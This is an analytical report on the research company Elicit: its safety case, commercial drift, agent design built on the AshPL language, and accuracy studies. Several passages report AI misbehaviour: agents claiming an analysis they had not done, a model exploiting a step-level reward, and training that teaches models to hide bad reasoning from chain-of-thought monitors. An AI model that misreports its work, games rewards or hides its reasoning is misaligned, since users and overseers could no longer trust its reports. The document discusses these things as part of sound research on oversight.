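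The history of the idea offers little evidence of Elicit's influence. Karnofsky cited the founders' 2022 essay, but according to Byrnes, he got the idea mainly from Christiano. MONA is also a way of training AI systems, while Elicit mostly checks the work of models that others have trained. If a laboratory adopted MONA, that would support Ought's belief in process supervision, but it would not show that Elicit's product had persuaded anyone.

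### Speeding up AI development

A tool that helps researchers may also help people make AI more powerful. When a reader raised this in 2022, Stuhlmüller answered for Ought that he expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, because it would lead to more and better thinking about that risk and would move machine learning towards designs that are easier to align. He conceded that it would contribute something to AI capabilities. But he argued that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI development greatly, it would also be very useful for safety research, so the benefits would grow along with the harm.

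The argument holds only if the tool is about equally useful to both groups and similar numbers of each use it. If ten people use Elicit to make AI more capable for every one who uses it for safety, equal help to each person still favours capabilities. There was also some evidence that the help was unequal. A reader commenting on *The Plan for Elicit*, Ought's 2022 roadmap, found the tool "far more useful for general ML/capabilities stuff than alignment". Much alignment research appeared on two online forums that Elicit did not seem to cover. This was one person's experience of an early product, but the gap in coverage was a plausible cause, since Ought confirmed that Elicit searched a database of academic papers and was still working on adding other sources.

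Stuhlmüller acknowledged the imbalance. He promised that Ought would focus on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, and admitted, "We're not doing this very well today". His stronger argument was that Elicit would be unlikely to help AI capabilities much compared with organisations working on them deliberately. That argument has held up, because AI laboratories can use their own models to speed up their research and are unlikely to be held back by the lack of a literature tool for drug companies.

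Selling to drug companies has therefore probably weakened this objection, since a tool that AI developers seldom use will do little to speed them up. But it has probably also weakened part of Stuhlmüller's reply, because the tool will do little to reduce risk if safety researchers seldom use it. Elicit's case would then depend on indirect benefits, such as what it learns about checking difficult work and what it later offers to governments.

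Cale raised a broader version of the worry, telling Ought that high-quality reasoning sounded like almost the most general kind of problem-solving and that people could use it to plan military robots. Stuhlmüller replied that tools usually serve the purpose they were designed for better than other purposes, and that Ought could monitor and restrict use. Monitoring can stop an obviously harmful project, but it does less to limit ordinary AI research, which Elicit would have no obvious reason to forbid.

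### What the market would build anyway

Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), shares Elicit's belief that AI should help people form true beliefs. He writes that if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of an AI takeover, his estimate of that risk would more than halve. But he worries that a lot of work in this area will stop mattering after a couple of years, and he proposes two tests for whether an improvement will last.

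One test is whether more computing power would solve the problem by default. AI researchers use the term "bitter lesson" for the tendency of methods that build in human knowledge to lose to general methods that use more computing power. The other test is whether industry already has strong reasons to do the work. For example, companies will spend heavily on AI agents that can pursue long tasks, so a small group that does the same will probably achieve little that lasts.

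Finnveden was setting priorities for the field, not reviewing Elicit, but his tests raise doubts about the company's original product. He gave automated, highly structured literature reviews, such as finding and combining randomised trials of medical treatments, as an example of work that is not ambitious enough. He thought that even perfect automation of such a task could do little for strategic decisions as a whole. He also expected future forecasting systems to move freely between kinds of evidence instead of following a fixed series of steps. If research assistants develop the same way, one built around a fixed procedure could lose its advantage.

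Elicit's later work does better. Finnveden was especially keen on experiments to find out which arguments and ways of dividing a question help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify, and Elicit's plan to make such tasks checkable is close to this. The plan's value to people outside Elicit would depend on whether the company runs careful comparisons and publishes what it learns, because a feature that only customers see could disappear with the next generation of models.

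The founders' windfall argument is that a safety measure will spread if it is profitable. This conflicts with the test of whether industry would have built the product anyway, because profit is also a reason to expect that someone else would have. The founders' best reply is that companies miss profitable options they haven't thought of, so a pioneer can bring a good design forward by several years or help it become standard before a worse one does. They also say that hard-to-verify work is difficult to sell, so larger companies would neglect it. Both replies are reasonable, but they require Elicit to have changed what other companies did, which revenue alone cannot show.

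Finnveden also wanted AI companies and governments to see what such tools can do as early as possible, because their decisions will matter most when AI can do nearly all economically valuable work. Elicit has done little publicly to show them. Its plan to begin elsewhere has some support from Finnveden, who suspected, though not strongly, that governments would be difficult to work with and that developers should first improve their tools outside government. He was also less critical of short-lived improvements than his tests might suggest, because the people who make them gain skills they can use on later models. If Elicit's product becomes obsolete, its staff may still know more than most people about helping others check AI's reasoning.

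### Whether the company has drifted

Stuhlmüller, the chief executive, gave the clearest warning that a company might drift from its aims when he wrote Ought's 2022 remark about the difficulty of making good choices as a for-profit. Critics who expect commercial pressure to matter therefore agree with him, though the remark does not show that he has chosen badly.

Selling a popular product is compatible with Ought's plan, so anyone who objects only to Elicit having ordinary business customers is also objecting to that plan. In 2022 Ought already thought the best outcome was a widely adopted tool that helped everyone think through the consequences of their actions. Stuhlmüller wanted careless people to use it too, so that they would notice more of the side effects of what they did. Ought had also considered spin-off products that were more commercial, to fund Elicit.

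Ought's promises about its priorities are a better measure of drift. Besides the pledge to focus on safety research, Ought said it favoured more altruistic users when deciding whom to work with and whose needs should guide improvements. It also said it would study Elicit's effects and change its plans if the costs outweighed the benefits. Since the sale, drug companies have become Elicit's main commercial focus, and the company says little about safety researchers in its public material. That looks like a change in whom the product serves first. The founders can answer that their 2026 plan treats drug companies as only a first step. But Ought made its promises as a charity, and the company's legal form does not oblige it to keep them.

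Byrnes's updates and Finnveden's essay, the main outside commentary here from after the sale, do not assess any of this. To do so, an outsider would need to know how many safety researchers use Elicit, how much of its engineering serves them, and whether the company has ever turned down revenue to protect its research aims.

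## Whether Elicit's reasoning can still be checked as it competes with end-to-end systems

In early 2025 Elicit's most advanced product was still close to what Ought had imagined. It automated systematic reviews, which aim to find and assess all the evidence on a question using a method that researchers set in advance. The software took every user through the same steps, chosen by Elicit's staff and carried out by language models: search for papers, screen them against criteria, extract data from those that pass, and write a report. Users could follow the work easily, but only if their question suited the procedure.

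That March or April, Elicit began rebuilding the product around its research agent, which plans its own work. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that the hard part was keeping the old product's transparency without losing the models' flexibility, since rigid systems tend to fall behind as models improve. In December 2025 Elicit released the first four workflows that used the agent, for tasks such as comparing rival products and analysing clinical trials. The full version, released in August 2026, also searches patents, regulatory databases, the web and customers' own files. Elicit still sells the fixed review alongside it.

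### How the agent runs a procedure

The agent depends on AshPL, a small programming language that Elicit designed. James Brady presented it in a talk that Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic describes a system in which one component writes a plan, another interprets it, and a set of models carries out the tasks. AI Learning's *Trustworthy Agentic Workflows with a Custom DSL*, a written lesson about the talk, gives the steps:

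1. A user asks a question, such as whether published trials of a compound found damage to the heart.
2. A Claude model writes a program that sets out the work. It does none of the searching or reading itself.
3. Software checks the program against the rules of the language and sends it back for redrafting if it breaks one.
4. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no language model inside it, runs the program. When it reaches a task such as screening a paper, it passes the task to a suitable model, perhaps a cheap one for screening and a stronger one for extracting data.
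5. The interpreter adds every action to a log and never alters earlier entries.

AshPL looks like Python but lacks the features that would let a program run forever, so software can list a program's steps before any of them runs. The interpreter also stores the result of each task. If a user changes one step, the interpreter reruns that step and whatever depends on it, and reuses the stored results for the rest. If it reran everything, the models might answer slightly differently each time, and the user could not tell which differences the change had caused. However, any mistakes in the stored results are reused too.

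Byun said that a customer could run one process over 10,000 documents and know that documents 5 and 9,999 had gone through the same steps. The interpreter can't skip a paper the way a model might. But this guarantee covers only the procedure, and the model can still misread a paper.

Elicit's design is meant to prevent the failure in Stuhlmüller's story about the toxicology papers, in which agents delivered an analysis and then admitted that they had not analysed 100 papers. The story is an anecdote from one informal trial, and he did not say how many papers each agent had read. He also did not say which of the three (Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit) made the admission, though he went on to present Elicit's language as the remedy. The admission is also weak evidence, because a model generates an account of its own work in the same way as any other output. Stuhlmüller said that models are easily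 swayed and will revise a probability after almost any objection. A record of the files each agent had opened would be much better evidence.

### What users can see

Ought wanted to limit end-to-end training and build systems from small parts that people understood. Elicit now takes large models that other companies trained mostly on outcomes and uses them within a procedure that people can check. In the fixed review, people decided how to divide the work, but in the agent, one of those models writes the procedure, and people can at most read and correct it.

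At the launch in August 2026, Elicit promised "process verification" and said users could follow the agent's reasoning and methods in real time and check claims through sentence-level citations. It did not say whether customers can open the AshPL program itself. For systematic reviews, Elicit records why it excluded each paper and gives a supporting quote. It attributes this design partly to its "long-held beliefs" in process supervision. Here the term refers to checking finished work rather than to training.

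Stuhlmüller distinguished a model's written reasoning from the record of its actions. He didn't know how far anyone could trust the written reasoning, and he thought OpenAI no longer showed it to most customers. The record of actions is firmer evidence, because if a model summarises a new paper's conclusions without ever opening the methods section, a reader knows it did not take the methods into account.

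Users cannot see why a model judged a paper irrelevant or picked one number over another. Elicit gives a reason, but a model writes that too. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues repeated the same extractions from different user accounts in 2025 and reported the results in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*. The extracted values matched 90 percent of the time, but the supporting quotes matched only 46 percent of the time and the written reasoning 30 percent. When they repeated the work after Elicit changed its algorithm, 77 percent of values matched the first run, along with 10 percent of quotes and none of the reasoning. Two passages can support the same fact, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. Still, an explanation that changes this much is unlikely to be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

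Elicit also chooses the models, and researchers have given conflicting accounts of which ones it uses. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) states that it ran on GPT-3. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a review that used Elicit a few months later, names the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families and notes that its authors could not control which models were used. Stuhlmüller says Elicit makes the choice because customers pay it to work out which model suits each task. That is convenient, but a scientist who wants to repeat a result exactly needs to know which model produced it.

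### Certificates of reasoning

Even a complete record may be too long to read. Ought built a tool called the Interactive Composition Explorer, which showed all the steps a set of language models had taken. Byun said the team learned from it that reading the steps in order is an inefficient way to find mistakes and does not scale. It is often better to test whether the claims are consistent with each other, or how much the conclusion changes when an input changes. This qualifies Ought's original picture of a reader who follows a tree of questions down to the faulty paragraph.

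Stuhlmüller would like AI systems to attach "certificates of reasoning" to their answers, meaning evidence that the system did the right kind of thinking. Mathematics already has a good example, the formal proof, which a computer can check regardless of how the author found it. For less exact subjects, a certificate might include citations, a list of what the system examined, and a description of how its conclusion would change with different inputs. A system could produce one even if nobody had supervised its process. Stuhlmüller considers the field very underdeveloped, partly because such certificates would be too much work for people to write, and people are also poor at observing their own thoughts.

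Certificates make the choice between checking outputs and checking process less clear-cut, and Stuhlmüller concedes that this choice is still open. If Elicit reports that no paper refutes a claim, the certificate has to show that the search would have found one if it existed. That requires a record of the process and good evidence that the search finds most of the relevant papers.

### How accurate the product is

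Prasad (2026), in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, tested this for Elicit in August 2026 with 5,486 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that lists relevant papers for each question. The test measured recall, the share of those papers that a search returns. Prasad sent each question unchanged to Elicit and to four web search services, which were restricted to academic sources. Elicit's first 50 results included 60.3 percent of the listed papers, compared with 40.3 percent for Exa. The other three services rarely returned 50 usable results, so only Exa could be compared with Elicit at that depth. In the first ten results, Elicit's lead over Perplexity was much smaller, at 39.1 to 35.7 percent.

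This is good evidence about search, although it comes from Elicit's own staff. It does not show that Elicit's design beats an end-to-end research agent, because the rivals only searched. Elicit ran a closer comparison on BioDecisionBench, a set of drug development decisions it wrote itself. Its agent's advice covered 76.7 percent of the key considerations, and Claude Opus 5's covered 68.8 percent.

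Independent results are older and less favorable. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder put the questions from four published reviews to Elicit, which selected 500 papers for each question and then screened them. On average, it ended up with 39.5 percent of the eligible papers, whereas the original searches had found 94.5 percent. The four reviews included 195 papers in total. Elicit did not select 91 of these, although 76 of the 91 were in the database it searched, and its screening then rejected another 34. Elicit did find 11 eligible papers that the original reviews had missed, and a much larger share of its results was relevant than in the original searches.

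Users could see the screening errors, because Elicit shows how each paper scored on each criterion. One paper met every criterion but was excluded because it scored 4.8 and the cut-off required more than 4.8. Anyone reading the table could have restored it. But users could not have told from the table that 91 papers were missing. Lau and Golder judged the selection of the 500 papers less transparent and less reproducible than an ordinary database search. In May 2026 Elicit acknowledged this weakness of semantic search, which matches meaning rather than exact words, and said that users could now also run reproducible keyword searches.

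The product has probably improved since those tests. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Elicit's search found 95.0 percent of the studies included in 888 reviews by Cochrane, a respected publisher of medical evidence. The authors work for Pfizer and Elicit, so the result is not independent. They also counted only studies with a standard digital identifier, and their published abstract does not state how many results each search could return, which matters because a longer list makes it easier to capture a high percentage of the studies.

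The evidence on data extraction follows a similar pattern. Tang and colleagues reported 95.6 percent accuracy on 319 tasks. Lagisz and colleagues, who did not help build Elicit but used free accounts it provided, found between 82 and 87 percent across seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. On a subset of 208 values, Elicit disagreed with the reference answers 10.6 percent of the time, while two people disagreed with each other 1.9 percent of the time. One common error was to treat ethics approval as proof that a study had registered its plan in advance. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, a 2025 study by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, compared Elicit with the general-purpose ChatGPT and found them about equally accurate, with scores between 88.8 and 92.2 percent.

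Elicit could still be the better choice in such a case, because a tool that is right more often can still make it harder to find out whether a particular answer is right. Stuhlmüller recalled a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data more accurately than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini made more claims that the evidence directly supported. A careful reader can work safely with a tool whose mistakes are visible. If nobody can check a more accurate tool's answers, the reader has to rely on its past record, which may be a poor guide to a new kind of question.

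### Whether people have time to check

In September 2026 Elicit introduced Routines, which run the agent daily or weekly without anyone starting it. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) gives the example of a user following CAR-T therapies, cancer treatments that use modified immune cells. Every Monday the agent looks for new evidence, updates the user's summary where the findings warrant it, and reports what it changed. The user approves the instructions and schedule beforehand and can later inspect the sources and question the findings.

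Routines could make checking easier, since a short list of changes takes less time to review than a new report. But the list contains only what the agent found and flagged as important. If the search misses a paper that contradicts the summary, the user has no reason to look for it, and the next update starts from the same incomplete summary. Only an occasional new search by another method would be likely to catch the omission.

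Users differ widely in how much they check. For *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a 2026 review of services for people who inject drugs, three researchers divided up all of Elicit's extractions and checked them for accuracy. Elicit also describes a venture fund founder whose automated agents run research tasks on a schedule and send her the reports as audio briefings. She chose Elicit because she wants citations she can trace, but she has to stop listening and open the report to trace one. When Elicit launched Routines, it gave no figures for how often users look at the sources, so it is unclear which habit is more common.

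### How laboratories train their models

Ought hoped to change how other people build AI. Laboratories were studying process supervision by 2022, when Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training models on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as giving feedback on the steps, with less human labelling. But the models needed feedback on the steps, or a learned substitute for it, to reason correctly. The best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0 percent to 3.4 percent. This supported Ought's concern that good results can hide bad reasoning, but also showed why a developer who cares only about results might not pay for process feedback.

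DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025, greatly strengthened the case for rewarding outcomes. Its developers trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The developers also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up, because steps were hard to define and judge and the model learned to exploit the reward. Elicit responded the same month with its essay against reinforcement learning, quoting the developers' admission that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Elicit also predicted that the method would have many more successes. Within a few months, it was rebuilding its own product to use more capable models.

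As of 2026, AI laboratories disclose little about how they train their models. Stuhlmüller said he was speculating, but he thought they often score final outputs against detailed criteria, including whether the output looks like expert reasoning, and seldom evaluate the process that produced it. He suggested testing the process by showing someone what a model had considered, but not its forecast, and asking whether they would expect that process to give a good answer. He believed laboratories were investing little in such work.

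They do monitor reasoning, however. Labenz had recently attended a San Francisco event about self-improving AI and came away thinking that plans for keeping such systems safe relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. As he understood it, developers try not to reward or punish that text, because research has shown that training against bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them. This gives laboratories a safety reason to check the reasoning without training on it. That reason applies less to Ought's original proposal, which was to train separate components on narrow tasks, than to rewarding one large model's private reasoning.

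Monitoring of this kind also requires models to keep reasoning in words. Stuhlmüller said that many people had experimented with models that reason in streams of numbers, and that he was surprised they had not had more success. He hoped nobody would succeed, but he did not rule it out. One possible explanation for the limited success so far is that small errors can be corrected when reasoning is in words, just as a listener can still recognise a slightly mispronounced word, so mistakes do not build up over a long chain.

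### Influence or convergence

Laboratories have made the software around their models more like Elicit. In late May 2026 Anthropic launched dynamic workflows in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that Claude writes a script that can direct hundreds of agents at once. A separate program runs the script, which Anthropic says users can read and rerun. In a launch post reproduced by TestingCatalog, a member of the Claude Code team promised a plan that Claude "strictly follows". This is close to the guarantee that Byun, speaking in June, said no other model could make. Elicit's language is more restrictive and so easier to check in advance, but an ordinary script can also apply the same step to 10,000 papers.

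Elicit had started work on its design about a year earlier. But Anthropic published Brady's talk only six days before the launch of workflows, probably too late for it to have inspired them. The companies could have exchanged ideas before then, since Elicit uses Anthropic's models. Stuhlmüller did not claim credit. He said the companies that make models were going "a little bit in that direction too" and that he had not followed the feature closely.

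Independent convergence is the more likely explanation, because many developers had the same problem. InfoQ (2026) reported that the feature seemed to formalise what many of them were already assembling by hand. In October 2025 Salesforce (2025) announced its own language for AI agents, because tasks such as refunds and loan applications have to follow strict steps. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) proposed another that December. These developers wanted reliable products and didn't need an argument about alignment to see the value of fixed steps. In its windfall argument of February 2024, Elicit predicted that other companies would copy its design out of self-interest. But if these developers would have chosen fixed steps anyway, Elicit deserves little of the credit. These tools also don't change how laboratories train the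 models inside them.

Elicit's most visible influence is on a smaller scale, in an AI Learning lesson that teaches readers to build a simple version of the AshPL system in about 45 minutes. The lesson recommends the full design only for projects that meet at least two of its listed conditions, such as having to answer to a regulator or running the same work many times. For a prototype, or a task where only the answer matters, it suggests an ordinary agent with good logs.
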